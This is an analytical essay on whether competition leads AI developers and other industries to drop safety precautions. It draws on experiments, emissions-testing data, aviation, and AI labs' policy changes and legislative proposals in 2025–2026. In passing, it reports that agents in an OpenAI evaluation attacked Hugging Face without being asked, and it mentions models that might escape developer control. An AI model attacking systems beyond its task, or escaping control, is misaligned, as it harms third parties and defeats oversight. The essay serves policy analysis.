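In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 other research teams to design their own online experiments testing whether competition makes people behave worse. Each experiment had a competitive and a non-competitive condition, and Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these. In one experiment, participants earned £0.10 for every puzzle they reported solving. The competitive version added £0.70 for reporting more than another participant, which increased the reward for lying. Other teams measured gifts to charity or to fellow participants.

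On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the non-competitive condition would behave better than a random person from the competitive one about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition made no difference. The organisers set a strict significance threshold of 0.005 in advance, which one of their two main analyses met (p = 0.004) and the other did not (p = 0.008).

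Results varied more between designs than chance would explain. The estimates imply that competition made behaviour worse in roughly 70 percent of designs and better in the other 30 percent. A single design is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, and most of the experiments on language models used only one design each.

The participants competed against strangers for small sums, so these experiments measure choices made in the moment. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied businesses with a lasting reason to cheat. New York State licenses private stations to test cars' emissions at a fixed price. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return the next year. A strict station therefore risks losing repair work worth far more than the test fee, while the public breathes the pollution from cars that a lenient station wrongly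 passes.

The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjustment for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. About 7 percent of cars failed, so the increase amounts to about 1.3 percent of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

Two comparisons point to competition rather than other possible differences between crowded and quiet areas. At 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, the pass rate did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The second comparison uses a rule that changed with model year. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several of its self-checks. The state accepted two unfinished self-checks in cars from model years 1996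 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so faults in those were harder to hide this way.

| | Change in pass rate per extra nearby station, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

Competition was associated with greater leniency where cheating was easy, but had no measurable effect where cheating was harder. A small technical change to the test apparently curbed leniency, which thousands of competing businesses would not do by themselves.

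Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations led a "race to the bottom", but their figures support this only in crowded areas. With no rivals nearby, new stations had a pass rate 0.96 points lower than established ones. They were more lenient than established stations only when they had five or more rivals nearby, and the average number of nearby rivals was 1.6.

Most of the effect probably came from managers who chose leniency or copied it from a neighbour, rather than from lenient stations replacing strict ones. Turnover was high, with 40 percent of new stations closing within a year, but lost customers alone would have removed strict stations very slowly. Suppose a strict station fails 7 cars in 100 and a lenient one fails half as many. About 42 percent of cars return to the same station the next year. Even if a failed test lowers that by 11 percentage points, the strict station keeps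 over 99 percent as many returning customers as the lenient one. At that rate, strict stations would take more than 200 years to fall from 90 percent of the market to half. This calculation leaves out drivers who ask around for a lenient station.

Carmakers also cheated more on emissions where competition was fiercer, according to a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from.

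In theory, competition does not always lead to misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models which kinds of misconduct can last in different markets. Markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising in niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. These conditions fit frontier AI poorly, because it has few developers and many of its safety decisions, such as how long to test a model or how well to guard its weights, may not provoke much emotion.

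### Airlines

In 1978 Congress ended federal control of US airlines' fares and routes. New airlines entered, fares fell and several old carriers went bankrupt, yet the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall over the following decades.

Congress had deregulated prices but kept the safety rules. Every airline still needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could ground its planes. An airline that wanted to undercut its rivals by skipping required maintenance had to get past the FAA's inspectors. When every airline must take a precaution, taking it puts an airline at almost no competitive disadvantage, even if it is expensive. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated crashes and published the causes, so the whole industry improved its practice after each accident.

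The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason to be cautious about relying on this example. Boeing had faced competitive pressure for years, but that pressure did the most damage where the company was checking its own work. Boeing developed the plane in a hurry to match a more efficient Airbus, and the FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide.

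ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, who suggests that AI companies should define success as airlines do, as being on time and not crashing. Reese observes that people tolerate AI failures but not plane crashes. An AI developer therefore gains less than an airline does from being more careful than its competitors.

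### Commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards it requires before it releases a dangerous capability. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

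The provision sets out in advance how OpenAI would respond to competitive pressure. It resembles tit-for-tat, except that OpenAI would loosen its requirements only part of the way to a rival's level. If every developer had the same clause and obeyed it, nobody would trigger it, but one developer without the clause could cause all the others to loosen their requirements.

Whether that would make the world less safe depends on the type of risk. If a rival's model already helps anyone who asks to build a biological weapon, refusals by OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before. That reasoning applies poorly to a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second badly controlled model adds to the danger from the first.

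In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment dated from the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, and version 3 removed it. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that US policy had moved towards competitiveness and that federal politics had made little progress on safety. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

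The company has since repeated the central argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The argument may be right, but every developer near the front can make it, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. It is also weaker when the leader is far ahead, because a developer with a three-month lead can pause for one month and still be in front.

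Anthropic's change is best described as choice under pressure, because the company cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason. Anthropic may also have been imitating OpenAI, which had adopted its conditional clause ten months earlier, but the order of events does not establish this. The change was not replacement, because the same company held both the old and the new policy. It was also more lasting than an agent's decision to break a rule once. A rewritten policy stays in force until somebody rewrites it again, so the commitment did not automatically return when competition eased.

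### The endorsements of 12 September 2026

Seven months later, the leaders of four rival laboratories publicly endorsed a slower pace on the same day. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that summer had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

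The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work.

The four endorsements came within nine hours, which suggests imitation, but the laboratories were also responding to the same events. All of them had seen the Hugging Face attack, congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were calling for action. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If a shared threat of regulation prompted the endorsements, they are poor evidence that one laboratory's restraint spreads to others.

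A practice that Amodei proposed in the essay provides better evidence of imitation. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. ABC News reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four such evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The practice had spread from one competitor to the other in about two months. However, it slowed neither company much, and slower training had not spread in the same way.

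Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic continued with its own listing. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) takes this as a sign that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests diverge, and that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself.

The government's response left most of the decisions with the companies. On 29 September, six AI firms signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether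 to give the accord legal force. Until it does, a company that breaks the accord risks damage to its reputation but can keep operating. The accord also sets no agreed pace for AI development.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

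Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

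The estimate is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continued. A delay in pretraining affects one stage of one model, while staff and existing models can go on improving methods for the next stage. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, as an experiment, between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait is shorter, but it applies again with every such model and directly slows the use of AI in AI research. Amodei has proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median estimates are as follows, if the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

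| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

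These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay was to have better protection when they do, and six weeks of security work could achieve that even if the delay didn't postpone them at all. Judging the delay by that purpose would require evidence of what changed in those weeks, such as whether attackers hired to steal the weights found it harder in January than in November.

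Anthropic put safety first under competitive pressure when it paused in November, so competition does not always make companies drop precautions. But the pause was voluntary, because in February Anthropic had given up a rule that could have forced it to pause. A choice is easier to reverse than a commitment, so rivals and regulators have less reason to count on Anthropic pausing again than if a rule required it.

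The circumstances may also have been unusually favourable. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. A company with that much money can survive a delay that might ruin a smaller company. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may object to the next delay.

### Whether cautious developers disappear

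If competition were replacing cautious companies, they should be failing or shrinking. None of the four laboratories whose leaders endorsed a slower pace had gone out of business, so the policy changes of 2025 and 2026 all happened inside surviving companies. With only four companies, even a real pattern of failures would be hard to distinguish from chance, as the fixation probabilities for small populations showed.

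Anthropic, the company most closely identified with safety, grew enormously. Its listing, which Hiscott and Hendrycks call the largest ever, valued it at $1.5 trillion. Competition could still select against cautious companies without bankrupting them, by reducing their share of customers, investment or talent, but Anthropic's record does not fit that either.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices attract people and that rivals then copy them, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". According to Amodei, candidates often choose Anthropic because of some safety practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts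 of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the hiring story appealing but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much candidates care. Mowshowitz's larger objection is to the strategy itself. Anthropic stays at the front to pull rivals towards better practices, but this also pulls them towards more powerful AI, a tension Amodei acknowledges. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because the standards at the "top" are still far too low and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example without being in the lead.

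The harshest criticism was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the listing. It argues that Anthropic is not a safe AI company because it warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses safety branding to attract investors and employees, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to a newsletter that Hendrycks co-wrote.

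The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about AI. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. Several run their own AI companies. The number of signatories therefore does not show how much support any particular remedy has.

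Amodei and the critics agree that a reputation for safety helps a company succeed, but they disagree about whether Anthropic's practice deserves that reputation. Competition can reward care only if investors, employees and customers can tell careful companies from companies that only sound careful. Otherwise, a company that drops a costly precaution while keeping its reputation does best. Anthropic's valuation is compatible with both accounts. The company may also have succeeded mainly because its models were good, and might have grown even faster with fewer precautions.

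Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the choices of customers and job applicants before and after a developer changes a specific commitment. If a reputation for safety depends on practice, Anthropic should have lost some applicants or customers after February 2026. Replacement may also occur inside a company, without changing its name or market share, if cautious staff leave and less cautious ones take over their work. ABC News mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. One resignation doesn't establish a trend, but companies and evaluators could look for one by tracking who leaves safety teams and why.

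### Shared rules and verification

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, calls the laboratories' situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some guarantee that the other will not take advantage. If the laboratories mean what they said in September, their position is closer to the one in *Racing to Ruin*, and verification could be enough. Otherwise, they are in a true prisoner's dilemma, and restraint also needs penalties.

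Financial markets add to the pressure. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the endorsements, and that even leaders who want to slow down have a strong incentive not to. A rule that applied to every developer would remove part of that incentive, because investors could not avoid the rule by moving their money to a faster rival.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call would look like a bid for regulation that protects them from competitors. According to ABC News, Altman agreed that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei holds that some steps require neither, but that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is meant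 to prevent agreements such as one among rivals to release products more slowly.

In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. The government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and from training it or using it internally. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

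Lifland supports the assessments, audits and evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block models, but disagrees with Amodei about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei would stop a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland expects such decisions to become disputes about judgement, because the science of assessing risk is immature, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is cruder but easier to check, much as New York's limit on unfinished self-checks was easier to enforce than a general duty to test cars honestly.

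Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR cannot. The emissions stations partly support this objection. New York revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010, but competition still increased leniency wherever mechanics could easily hide it. Penalties were not enough there without good detection, and evaluators who can detect problems but not penalise them might not be enough either. An evaluator's public report could still drive away a company's customers or staff, if they care about its findings.

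No legislation had followed by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal efforts as largely stalled but expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may resist. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration presented its accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

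### Agreement with China

A US law would bind the four laboratories but not their Chinese competitors, and Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down alone. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay by all the US companies slowed them by the full six weeks, it would use up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead. It would use up far less if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right.

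Amodei's own target is an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He writes in the September essay that this could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. The United States cannot give up that much time without falling behind, unless it also slows China down or reaches an agreement. Amodei favours export controls on AI hardware to slow China and talks to reach an agreement.

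ABC News describes the levels of agreement that Amodei considers possible, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

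Training runs are harder to count than missiles, so a limit on the speed of AI development would need inspections that neither government has accepted. A ban on weapons uses is easier to agree on because a developer gives up almost nothing by obeying it. For the same reason, the ban would do little to relieve the pressure that led OpenAI and Anthropic to make their safety commitments conditional.

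Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

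Their disagreement depends heavily on how China would respond to American restraint. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China. But Chinese developers had no more reason to trust an American promise to slow down than Anthropic had to trust one from OpenAI. The laboratories had not yet shown one another, let alone a foreign government, how such a promise could be verified.
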